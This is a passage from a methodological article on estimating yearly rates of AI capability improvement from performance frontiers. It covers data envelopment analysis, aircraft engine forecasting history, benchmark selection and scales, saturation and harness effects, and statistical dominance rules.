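# Estimating Rates of AI Capability Improvement from Multi-Dimensional Performance Frontiers

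## What a performance frontier measures and where the method comes from

A performance frontier is the set of best combinations of performance available at a given date, where improving one quantity means worsening another. Economists use such frontiers to compare firms and public bodies, and technology forecasters have used them for aircraft and computer hardware. For AI models, the frontier is used to estimate how much the available models improve each year in quality, speed and price together.

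The simplest way to measure progress is to track the highest score so far on one test. This record can overstate progress, because a developer may set a new one by building a larger model or letting it work longer on each question. Users then get better quality but pay more or wait longer, and quality at the old price and speed may not have improved. The record can also miss progress, because a model that matches last year's best score at a tenth of the price doesn't set a new one. A performance frontier shows both kinds of change, but it is less convenient than a ranking because it gives several best models instead of one.

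A *dimension* is a measured quantity on which an analyst compares models, such as a test score, speed or price. The *frontier* is the set of best combinations just described. A *target*, or target vector, is a set of values, one for each dimension, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach it. The *rate* is the factor by which the frontier moves outward in a year.

### Five invented models

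The models and numbers in this table are invented for the worked calculations that follow. The first dimension is the length of task a model can complete, in hours. The second is the number of standard tasks it completes per dollar, used instead of price so that higher is better.

| Model | Released | Task length (hours) | Standard tasks per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 0 | 1 | 8 |
| B | Year 0 | 4 | 4 |
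| C | Year 0 | 6 | 1 |
| D | Year 1 | 2 | 12 |
| E | Year 2 | 8 | 6 |

In year 0 all three models are on the frontier. A buyer who moves from A to B gains three hours of task length but gets half as many tasks per dollar. Moving from B to C adds two more hours but cuts tasks per dollar by three quarters. Which of the three is best depends on the work. D then beats A on both dimensions, a relation analysts call dominance. A year later E dominates both B and C, so only D and E are on the frontier by year 2.

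The record task length stayed at 6 hours from year 0 to year 1, then rose by a third to 8 hours in year 2. The record for tasks per dollar rose from 8 to 12 in the first year and did not change in the second. Neither series shows the improvement for a buyer who wanted a balanced model. That buyer could choose B in year 0 and E in year 2, and E has twice the task length and 1.5 times the tasks per dollar. B never held either record, so its replacement by E does not appear in either series.

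A target on these dimensions might be a model that completes 10-hour tasks at 10 standard tasks per dollar. None of the five models reaches it. E is closer than D on task length, and D already exceeds the required number of tasks per dollar, but forecasters have to estimate when one model will meet both requirements.

### Yearly factors and doubling times

Suppose that performance grows by a factor g every year. The time it takes to double is

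doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a factor of 1.5 a year this gives 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. A factor of 1.2 gives 3.8 years and a factor of 3 gives a little under eight months. To go the other way, raise 2 to the power of one divided by the doubling time: performance that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

When a comparison spans t years, the analyst first converts the total gain F to a yearly factor, F^(1/t). The step from B to E is a gain by a factor of at least 1.5 on both dimensions over two years. The yearly factor is therefore the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, and the doubling time is 3.4 years, twice what it would be if the same gain had taken one year.

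For a frontier, the factor applies to all dimensions together. A rate of 1.5 means that after a year, a buyer who keeps the same mix of qualities can get 1.5 times as much of each. This makes sense for hours and tasks per dollar, which can double many times, but little sense for a percentage of correct answers, which cannot exceed 100.

### Engines and fighter aircraft

The economic side of the method goes back to Michael Farrell, a Cambridge economist who came to it through an interest in how businesses set prices. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) describes his 1957 analysis of business efficiency as his most lasting achievement. Later work adopted his idea of scoring a firm by its distance from the best practice among its peers.

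Technology forecasting developed separately, mostly for military reasons. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. One widely used approach is to fit a curve to past values and extend it into the future, as with Moore's law for computer processors. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) points out that the success of this approach depends on choosing a suitable curve, and that the field has no generally accepted best method.

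RAND, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force, was studying the cost of new weapons. How precisely planners could estimate a programme's cost and schedule turned out to depend partly on the size of the technical advance it sought, which RAND first ranked using expert opinion. Alexander and Nelson (1972), in *Measuring Technological Change*, tried to replace expert opinion with a numerical measure, using aircraft turbine engines as the test case.

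Alexander and Nelson objected to the usual practice of plotting one variable against time. An engine's pressure ratio, for instance, depends on what the engine is for, so engines of the same date vary widely. One manufacturer combined thrust, weight and fuel consumption into a single index, but a fixed formula gives no independent measure of how much of one quality designers must give up for another. Alexander and Nelson started instead from this trade-off. At any given time, an engine with a certain thrust has a minimum achievable weight, and these pairs of thrust and weight trace a curve. As technology improves, the curve shifts so that the minimum weight for the same thrust falls. They defined technological change as the movement of this curve or, with more than two characteristics, of the corresponding surface.

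To estimate it they turned the problem round and predicted an engine's date from its characteristics. The data covered 47 American engines from the early 1940s to the late 1960s, dated in most cases by the 150-hour endurance test that an engine had to pass before it went into production aircraft. Their preferred equation was

predicted date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(turbine inlet temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel consumption) + 11.7 ln(maximum dynamic pressure)

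plus a fixed adjustment for turboprop and turboshaft engines. The date is in quarters of a year, counted from late 1942, and fuel consumption is per pound of thrust. The equation accounted for about 90% of the variation in dates.

The coefficients convert performance into time. Doubling the thrust while everything else stays the same adds 18.8 × ln 2, or 13 quarters, to the predicted date, so the doubling time for thrust is about 3.3 years. Halving the weight adds about 4.6 years. An engine that arrived before its predicted date was ahead of the trend. The standard error was 9.6 quarters, so about a third of engines could be expected to miss their predicted dates by more than 2.4 years. Alexander and Nelson warned against using the equation for fine distinctions.

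They also compared American with Soviet engines. An equation fitted to 28 Soviet engines gave temperature a different weight than the American equation did, apparently because designers in the two countries had emphasized different parts of the engine. Which country leads can therefore depend on the choice of equation. Economists call this the index number problem, and it affects any measure with several dimensions. Here it made little difference, since both equations showed an early Soviet lead that disappeared in the early 1950s, though with considerable statistical uncertainty.

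The predicted dates proved useful for their original purpose. *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs* (Nelson and Timson, 1974) added them to equations for the cost of engines and got better estimates than with the conventional variables alone. But Alexander later became more sceptical. *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (Alexander and Mitchell, 1984) studied milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that measures based on product characteristics are unreliable because they leave out important variables.

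The F-5E fighter shows how this happens. The forecaster Joseph Martino, who credited Alexander and Nelson with the link between regression and technology forecasting, applied the approach to US fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1982. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) recounts that he had 17 characteristics to choose from but too few aircraft to use them all, and that many of them were correlated. He kept four: maximum speed, flying hours between failures, payload and missile range. In his equation, an additional Mach number of speed made the predicted first flight about five and a half years later. The F-5E's designers had sacrificed the distance it could fly, which was the shortest of the aircraft examined. Because distance was not among the four variables, the F-5E looked like an advanced design that had flown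 earlier than its characteristics implied.

### From the average to the frontier

Another limitation of regression is that it fits a surface through the middle of the data, so the engine and fighter equations describe the average trend of new designs, not the best available. The method for estimating the frontier itself came from a different field. *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units* (Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes, 1978) introduced data envelopment analysis (DEA) to compare not-for-profit organizations, whose results have no market prices by which to add them up. For each organization, DEA uses linear programming to find the weights that give it the highest score, on condition that no organization scores above 1 with those weights. An organization that still scores below 1 lies inside the frontier.

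Comparing AI models raises much the same difficulty. People don't agree on how many points on a coding test are worth a second of waiting, so any fixed set of weights would be a matter of opinion. DEA doesn't require fixed weights, but the analyst still has to choose which dimensions to include.

DEA on its own compares cases at a single point in time. Technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA), introduced in 2001, draws frontiers for successive dates and derives a yearly rate from their movement. Researchers have applied it to database systems, microprocessors, hard disk drives and portable flash storage. Inman and colleagues also tried it on Martino's fighters, and for the aircraft that flew after 1960, its predictions came closer to the actual dates than the regression's did.

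### The first use on language models

Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022) applied DEA to language models in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*. They believed they were the first to use the method to compare machine learning models' performance with the resources they consume. They studied 14 models: nine simple classifiers built on word counts or ready-made word vectors, and five transformers from the BERT family, which are small by the standards of today's chatbots. They trained each transformer at three learning rates (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns), for a total of 24 cases.

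The experiments produced over 100 metrics. With that many dimensions, almost every case would be on the frontier, since nearly every model is best at something. A rule of thumb in DEA is to have at least twice as many cases as dimensions. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only four metrics. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters. The outputs were samples processed per second and the average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English sentence understanding.

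Four cases lay on the frontier when the calculation allowed for diminishing returns:

| Case on the frontier | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.830 |
| DistilRoBERTa-base | 0.815 |
| Linear classifier on word counts, vocabulary of 1,000 | 0.591 |
| Linear classifier on 50-dimensional word vectors | 0.408 |

A list of record scores would have contained only RoBERTa-base. The last model in the table has less than half its score and is on the frontier because it needs so few resources. BERT-large scored 0.800 but fell inside the frontier, because it took a lot of time and space to get results that other models nearly matched or exceeded. A place on the frontier means that no mixture of the other models performs at least as well with fewer resources. It doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for any particular job.

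The result depends on how the calculation is set up, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is subjective. The original 1978 form of DEA assumes that twice the resources should yield twice the output. Under that assumption, RoBERTa-base drops from an efficiency of 1 to 0.501, and only the two simple classifiers stay on the frontier. This seems a poor assumption for language models, where extra training usually brings diminishing returns. The use of a logarithm for parameter counts is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues used it because raw counts would have done little more than separate transformers from everything else. But cutting the logarithm by a tenth means shrinking a model from 100 million parameters to about 16 million, which is a large reduction.

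The 24 cases also carry no release dates in the analysis. They give a frontier for one moment and no rate of improvement.

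## Choosing the dimensions, tests and scales

Zhou and colleagues collected over 100 metrics for their small language models and kept four. Anyone who draws a frontier must similarly decide, in order, which capabilities to include, which test to use for each, what scale to record the scores on, and how to handle missing scores. These choices all come before the linear programming, and each can change the estimated rate.

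### Capabilities and the tests that stand for them

The capabilities included in the frontier should depend on the decision it is meant to inform. The F-5E looked advanced because Martino's equation left out the quality its designers had sacrificed, and an AI model can look advanced for the same reason. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, with GPT-5.5, the flagship released eleven weeks earlier. Luna won seven of ten tests of agentic work (using tools over many steps) and professional work (tasks that people are paid to do). On a test of recall from very long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. An analyst who averages only the ten work tests will conclude that the budget model has caught up at a fifth of the token price. If long-text recall is included as a dimension, GPT-5.5 remains clearly on the frontier.

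The analyst then needs a test for each capability. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) proposes choosing tests statistically, by adding them one at a time and always picking the one that accounts for the most remaining variation in scores. Seven of 12 tests covered 90% of the variation among 148 fairly strong models. Four of the seven (MUSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU) were selected in more than 90% of repeated samples, and Wang recommends keeping those four permanently.

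But the gain over picking tests at random is small. Wang compared the ranking from a few tests with the ranking from all 12, using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Two well-chosen tests reached 0.71, while two random ones averaged 0.53. With seven tests, random choice did slightly better, at 0.785 against 0.774.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee that a test's questions are sound. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives rates of invalid questions for nine tests, from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. The rate for a whole test may therefore be much lower, but GSM8K is still an odd choice for a permanent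 core.

### Missing scores

No model has taken every test. The analyst can drop tests, drop models or fill the gaps with estimates.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) dropped both tests and models by a rule fixed before looking at any scores. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which puts every model through the same tests under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 13 tests on which at least 60 configurations had scores, then the 421 configurations with scores on at least eight of those tests. Zhu then set aside a test of image understanding because few configurations had taken it. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 remaining tests.

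Keeping only models with a score on every test avoids missing data, but it tends to shorten the period over which a rate can be estimated, because evaluators seldom run new tests on old models.

In one analysis of 31 tests and 49 models, Wang filled in missing scores with the average, because the largest block without gaps had 32 models and only four tests. This is risky when estimating a frontier, because a specialist model that wasn't tested on its best subject gets a mediocre score there and may drop off the frontier, while a weak model gets a higher score than it would have achieved. Filling gaps with averages also weakens the correlations between tests, which makes the tests look more independent than they are.

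### Percentages, odds and hours

Most tests report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Percentages are poorly suited to estimating rates of improvement because they cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% in a year multiplies the score by about 1.056, and another year of growth at that rate would bring it to 100.3%.

The odds of success are the number of right answers for each wrong one. For a score p, written as a fraction,

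odds = p / (1 − p)

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1. It also halves the errors, so the number of questions per error doubles from 10 to 20. The three measures behave differently along the scale:

| Rise in score | Score multiplied by | Errors divided by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 2.00 | 1.06 | 2.11 |
| 50% to 55% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
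| 90% to 95% | 1.06 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

The factor by which the odds improve is always the factor by which the raw score rises multiplied by the factor by which the error rate falls. For a given gain in points, the score factor is larger near the bottom of the scale, the error factor is larger near the top, and the odds factor is the same at equal distances from either end.

The choice of scale greatly affects the estimated rate of improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software projects, Kaliaperumal lists 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 97% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Over those 21 months, the score grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the number of tasks per failure by 5.0 and the odds of success by 7.5. Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 models, rather than using only the first and last, and found that the odds grew by a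 factor of 5.8 a year. The fit accounted for 78% of the variation, though some of the scores came from developers and others from independent testers.

The case for using odds assumes that the difficulties of a test's tasks follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. If a model solves every task below a certain difficulty and fails the rest, a steady rise in ability then produces a steady rise in log-odds. On a test with many easy tasks, a gap and then a cluster of very hard ones, scores would stall even if ability rose steadily. Odds are also the wrong quantity for some purposes. For example, a company that pays someone to correct every failure cares about the number of failures.

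A method that multiplies every dimension by a common factor needs odds, which are always positive, rather than log-odds, which are zero at 50% and negative below it. Log-odds are still convenient for fitting trends, because a constant yearly factor in the odds becomes a straight line.

Scales such as hours or dollars have no upper limit. A model that moves from 1-hour to 2-hour tasks doubles its task length, and so does one that moves from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks. Doubling means the same thing in both cases, though the second may be harder or easier to achieve.

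A nonlinear change of scale alters the growth factor, though a change of unit, such as from hours to minutes, does not. If performance grows by a factor g, its square grows by g² and its square root by √g. For the invented models B and E, the yearly rate of 1.22 came from the smaller of two gains, 1.5 in tasks per dollar. Recording task length as the square root of hours reduces its gain from 2 to 1.41. That is now the smaller gain, so the yearly rate drops to 1.19. E still beats B on both dimensions, because a change of scale that keeps the order of the scores affects how far apart the models are but not which is better.

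Some published scales look open-ended but don't support ratios. Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, uses ratings modelled on the Elo system in chess. Stanford HAI reports ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and 1,454 for GLM-5, the best model with publicly available weights, and describes this as a lead of 3.4%. But the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 2% even though the votes were the same. The difference of 49 points is meaningful, because under the usual Elo formula it corresponds to Claude Opus 4.6 winning about 57% of comparisons with GLM-5.

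The same report expresses other scores as a percentage of a human baseline. Dividing by a constant doesn't change growth factors, but readers can mistake the result for a raw score. For example, the report shows SWE-bench Verified scores rising from about 60% to nearly 100% between 2024 and 2025. These figures are apparently relative to the human baseline, since the report also gives a score of about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025.

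Zhu put all 12 tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This works for studying correlations but not for estimating a yearly improvement factor, because about half the resulting values are negative.

### How many dimensions the tests contain

Thirty-one tests don't amount to 31 dimensions if the same models do well on most of them. Wang estimates the number from the correlations between tests. The table of correlations for k tests has k eigenvalues, which add up to k and show how much of the variation in scores lies along each of k independent directions. The effective dimension is

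d = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If all tests are perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue is k, the others are zero and d is 1. If the tests are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and d is k. Two tests with a correlation of r have eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r, so d = 2 / (1 + r²). At a correlation of 0.8 the two tests count as 1.2 dimensions.

Wang applied the formula to four collections of scores, first for all models and then for the better half by average score:

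| Collection | Tests | Models | Effective dimension, all models | Effective dimension, better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Extended set of academic tests | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Epoch AI's collection | 31 | 49 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

Wang calls the better half of the models the "frontier", but this group is much larger than the set of models on a performance frontier. In the first three collections, the number rises in this group. When small and large models are mixed, the large ones tend to score higher on everything, which hides other differences.

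The last row covers the widest range of subjects, from coding and mathematics to writing and images, and uses scores gathered by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. This is the analysis with the filled gaps, and Wang calls the result "indicative, not definitive". The fall from 7.12 to 5.71 is hard to interpret because even unrelated tests correlate somewhat by chance, and more so when there are fewer models. For 31 unrelated tests, the formula would give roughly 19 with 49 models and 14 with 25, so the smaller number of models may explain part of the fall.

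An effective dimension of 7.12 also doesn't mean that an analyst should use seven dimensions. *BenchScope* (2026), a study of 22 benchmarks, treats effective dimension as an upper bound on how much independent information a set of scores contains. For BigCodeBench, a programming test, the formula gave 29, but only about eight dimensions were statistically significant against shuffled scores. Wang ran a similar check on the first two collections in the table, with all models included, and found only one eigenvalue larger than chance would produce.

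### One general factor or several

Zhu studied the Artificial Analysis leaderboard to find out whether tests of paid or practical work measure something that academic tests miss. Four of the 12 tests covered paid or practical work. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. The other three involve using a computer terminal, handling banking procedures or helping a simulated customer. Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance and used two kinds of test on the 96 complete configurations.

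The structural test looks for factors, hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. A standard rule keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there is one general factor, and the four practical tests don't form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. Wang's formula would give these 12 tests an effective dimension of no more than 1.6.

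The predictive test compared two ways of predicting the score on each practical test from the other 11 scores, one using their plain average and one using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 in the units of the analysis, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, so the scores contain some structure that a single number doesn't capture.

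Zhu argues that neither result is a mistake. A factor has to explain a lot of variation to pass the structural rule, which is harder with a sample of 96, while prediction can pick up small but consistent differences. The predictive result is more fragile, because it holds for linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. It also appears for the eight other tests, and the other practical tests were always among the predictors. The predictive result therefore supports having more than one dimension, but gives little reason to make practical work a separate one.

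Other choices also affect the results. Converting scores to log-odds raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%, and keeping one configuration per model raised it to 90.2%. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found between one and eight factors, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend from every test cut the factor's share to 59.6%, but the interval around that drop includes zero.

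A frontier depends on the best models, and differences between subjects are easier to see among them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capability index, a single score estimated from many tests, with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also led in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An overall ranking would put Astra first, while a frontier with mathematics and software engineering as separate dimensions would include both models.

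Such differences can still be small. On 14 tests of models from the first seven months of 2026, Kaliaperumal found that GPT-5.6 Sol alone averaged 97.6% of the best score available on each test. Choosing the better of Sol and Claude Fable 5 for each test raised the average to 100%.

This evidence favours a few broad dimensions over a single score or a separate dimension for every test. Zhu's three exploratory factors suggest one possible grouping into practical work with tools, academic knowledge, and physics with other hard reasoning. The factors are strongly correlated, and Zhu did not use a rule to choose how many there should be, so the grouping is a starting point to check on other data.

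### When measurement looks like progress

An analyst can also mistake a change in a test, or its failure, for a change in the models. The most common such problem is saturation, when the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Zhu cites *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) as finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. According to Stanford HAI, tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

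Saturation can make progress appear to slow. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Kaliaperumal reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 at the end of 2024. The odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year up to GPT-4 and 1.4 a year after it. Yet the odds on SWE-bench Verified grew almost sixfold a year from late 2024, so the slowdown on MMLU probably has more to do with the test than with the models.

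Log-odds don't solve this problem, and close to the ceiling they add another. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer raises the odds by 4% if the score was 50%, but by 52% if it was 97%. Faulty questions also lower the ceiling. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97% and its odds are about 32.

FrontierMath is an example of a test that its developer later corrected. Epoch AI built it from original problems that typically take a mathematician hours and sometimes days. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, supports the project. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru,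 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that the new version of FrontierMath "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". At least part of such an increase comes from correcting the test. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. If a third of a test's official answers were wrong, a model that solves 60% of sound problems would score 40% before the correction and 60% after. Its odds of success would rise by a factor of 2.25 although the model is the same. Combining old models' scores on the old version with new models' scores on the new one would make this correction look like progress. Epoch addressed this problem by running the corrected test on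 a selection of earlier models.

Even on an unchanged test, scores depend on the harness, the software, tools and settings around the model. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On 3 September 2026, Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported two results for the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that runs the test, describes the two harnesses:

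| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

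The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard harness, and many news reports, including TNW's, compared that with Astra's 99.9%. The odds rose by a factor of about 20 between the two models in the standard harness alone, but the comparison across harnesses gives a factor of almost 12,000. Rounding makes the larger factor even less meaningful, since a reported 99.9% could stand for odds from about 670 to 2,000.

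A frontier of what is available to buyers could reasonably include the adapter result, since someone who can use Astra with these features benefits from them. But then each older model has to be tested with its own best harness too. To measure the rate of improvement in the models themselves, the harness has to stay the same.

Even with a consistent harness, a gain on one test may not carry over to other tasks. A second test of the same capability, kept out of the frontier calculation, can reveal this. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%, but on Witness, an independent puzzle test, it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Kaliaperumal considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles.

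### Checks before drawing a frontier

- **Rules first.** Write down the capabilities, the tests and the rule for missing scores before looking at which models come out ahead.
- **Like with like.** Record the test version, harness, effort setting and tester for every score. Where one of them changes, rerun some older models or start a new series.
- **Room at the top.** Look for audits of faulty questions and compare the gaps between leading models with sampling error. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3 points for a score of 90% on 100 questions. A test whose leaders differ by less than that can't rank them reliably.
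- **A usable scale.** Every dimension should be positive, with higher values better and ratios that mean something. Odds, hours and tasks per dollar qualify. Elo ratings, log-odds and standardized scores don't.
- **Few enough dimensions.** Combine tests that rank the models in nearly the same order. The rule of thumb of two cases per dimension applies at the earliest date in the series, when there are fewest models.
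- **Alternative choices.** Repeat the calculation with complete cases only, and with error rates in place of odds. If the yearly factor changes a lot, publish the range along with the preferred figure.

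## Deciding when one model dominates another

A model is on the frontier if no other available model dominates it, so the frontier depends on what exactly counts as dominance. Suppose an analyst records models X and Y on several dimensions, all scaled so that higher is better, and writes xᵢ and yᵢ for their values on dimension i. There are two standard definitions:

- X **weakly dominates** Y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every dimension and xᵢ > yᵢ on at least one.
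- X **strictly dominates** Y if xᵢ > yᵢ on every dimension.

For the five invented models, the comparisons that matter in year 2 are these:

| Models | Task length (hours) | Standard tasks per dollar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | 2 against 1 | 12 against 8 | D dominates A |
| E and B | 8 against 4 | 6 against 4 | E dominates B |
| E and C | 8 against 6 | 6 against 1 | E dominates C |
| D and E | 2 against 8 | 12 against 6 | Neither dominates |

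All three cases of dominance are strict. The two definitions differ only when models tie on a dimension. Suppose a sixth model, F, completes 8-hour tasks at 5 standard tasks per dollar. E dominates F weakly but not strictly, because their task lengths are equal. Strict dominance would leave F on the frontier, although a buyer could switch to E and get more for each dollar at the same task length. Weak dominance removes F, which is consistent with the definition of a frontier, so from here on "dominance" alone means weak dominance.

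Some mathematical work drops the requirement that the dominating item be better on at least one dimension. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) removes an item if any other is at least as good on every dimension, so two identical items remove each other. This makes no difference when ties are practically impossible. But on saturated tests, several models can share a perfect score, and this definition would remove them all.

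In many pairs, neither model dominates the other. For example, E doesn't dominate A because A completes 8 tasks per dollar and E completes only 6. A is off the frontier in year 2 only because D dominates it.

The word "benchmark" has two meanings. In AI it usually means a test, such as SWE-bench Verified, but in product planning it can also mean a reference product against which a company measures later ones. Calling the first a test and the second a reference model avoids confusion. Whether a model dominates the reference model doesn't settle whether it is on the frontier. If A is the reference model, D dominates it and E doesn't, yet both are on the frontier. A model with 2-hour tasks at 9 tasks per dollar would also dominate A, but it would not be on the frontier because D would dominate it.

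### Why dominance becomes rare

Each added dimension gives an older model another chance to beat a newer one. If scores are random and independent, model X beats model Y on all d dimensions with probability 1/2^d, which is one in four for two dimensions and one in 1,024 for ten.

If 100 models each have two random scores, an average of about 5.2 of them will be undominated. When the models are sorted from best to worst on the first score, the tenth is undominated only if it beats all nine before it on the second, which has a probability of 1/10. The nth model likewise has a probability of 1/n, so the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100.

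With more dimensions, a model is undominated if none of those ahead of it on the first dimension dominates it on the rest. Writing m(d, n) for the expected number of undominated models among n, the recurrence that Jacobovic and Zuk give becomes

m(d, n) = m(d−1, 1)/1 + m(d−1, 2)/2 + … + m(d−1, n)/n

with m(1, n) = 1. For 100 models this gives:

| Dimensions | Expected number undominated |
|---|---|
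| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) finds that dominance among n points almost disappears at about 2 log₂ n dimensions. For 100 models, that is roughly 13 dimensions. About one model is then dominated, and the frontier includes nearly every model the analyst tested.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a frontier drawn from tests of quality usually contains fewer models than the table gives for independent scores. If the scores were perfectly correlated, it would contain a single model. Better models are often slower and more expensive, so including speed and price can leave more models undominated than independent scores would.

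One odd test can also keep an obsolete model on the frontier, because any model with the sole top score on one dimension is on the frontier, however bad it is at everything else. Suppose the analyst adds a test of crossword clues on which, for no obvious reason, C's odds of success are 3 and E's are 2.5. E then no longer dominates C, although E handles longer tasks and completes six times as many per dollar.

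An analyst can guard against this by requiring a minimum level on each dimension. It also helps to list the dimensions that keep each old model on the frontier. If the only one is a crossword test that no user cares about, the analyst should probably drop that test.

### When a lead is too small to count

The definitions treat every score as exact. But a model that leads by one point on one set of questions might trail by one point on another, and a rule for dominance should allow for this.

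One such rule uses a confidence interval for the difference xᵢ − yᵢ on each dimension, together with a margin, the largest loss that the analyst considers unimportant. X then dominates Y if two conditions hold:

1. On every dimension, the interval excludes a loss larger than the margin.
2. On at least one dimension, the whole interval is above zero.

Suppose X scores 81% and Y scores 80% on the same 400 questions, and they cost the same. X was right where Y was wrong on 30 questions, and Y was right where X was wrong on 26. The standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 26)/400, or 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval for X's lead of −2.7 to +4.7 points. Since this includes zero, the lead isn't statistically significant, and X doesn't count as dominating Y even though it scored higher at the same cost.

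Comparing the models question by question makes the interval narrower, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated would widen the interval from 3.7 to about 5.5 points on either side.

Now suppose that Y costs half as much as X. At face value neither dominates, because X still leads by a point. Under the rule, Y dominates X with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2, because the data are consistent with Y being up to 4.7 points worse. The margin is needed because a difference that is not statistically significant does not show that Y is as good as X. On a very short test, hardly any difference is significant, so without a margin the cheapest model would dominate almost everything.

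Resampling extends this to the whole frontier. The analyst draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, rescores every model on it and finds the frontier again. This is done thousands of times, and the share of resamples in which a model is on the frontier shows how secure its place is. *ROM* (2026), a study of how to cut short needless reasoning by language models, used 20,000 resamples. Its method was more accurate than the unmodified model in 22 of 25 settings, but the gain was statistically significant in only 14 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

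The full list of frontier models is less stable than each model's place on it. If 12 models each had an independent 95% chance of being on the frontier, all 12 would be on it at once only 54% of the time.

### Tolerances and majorities

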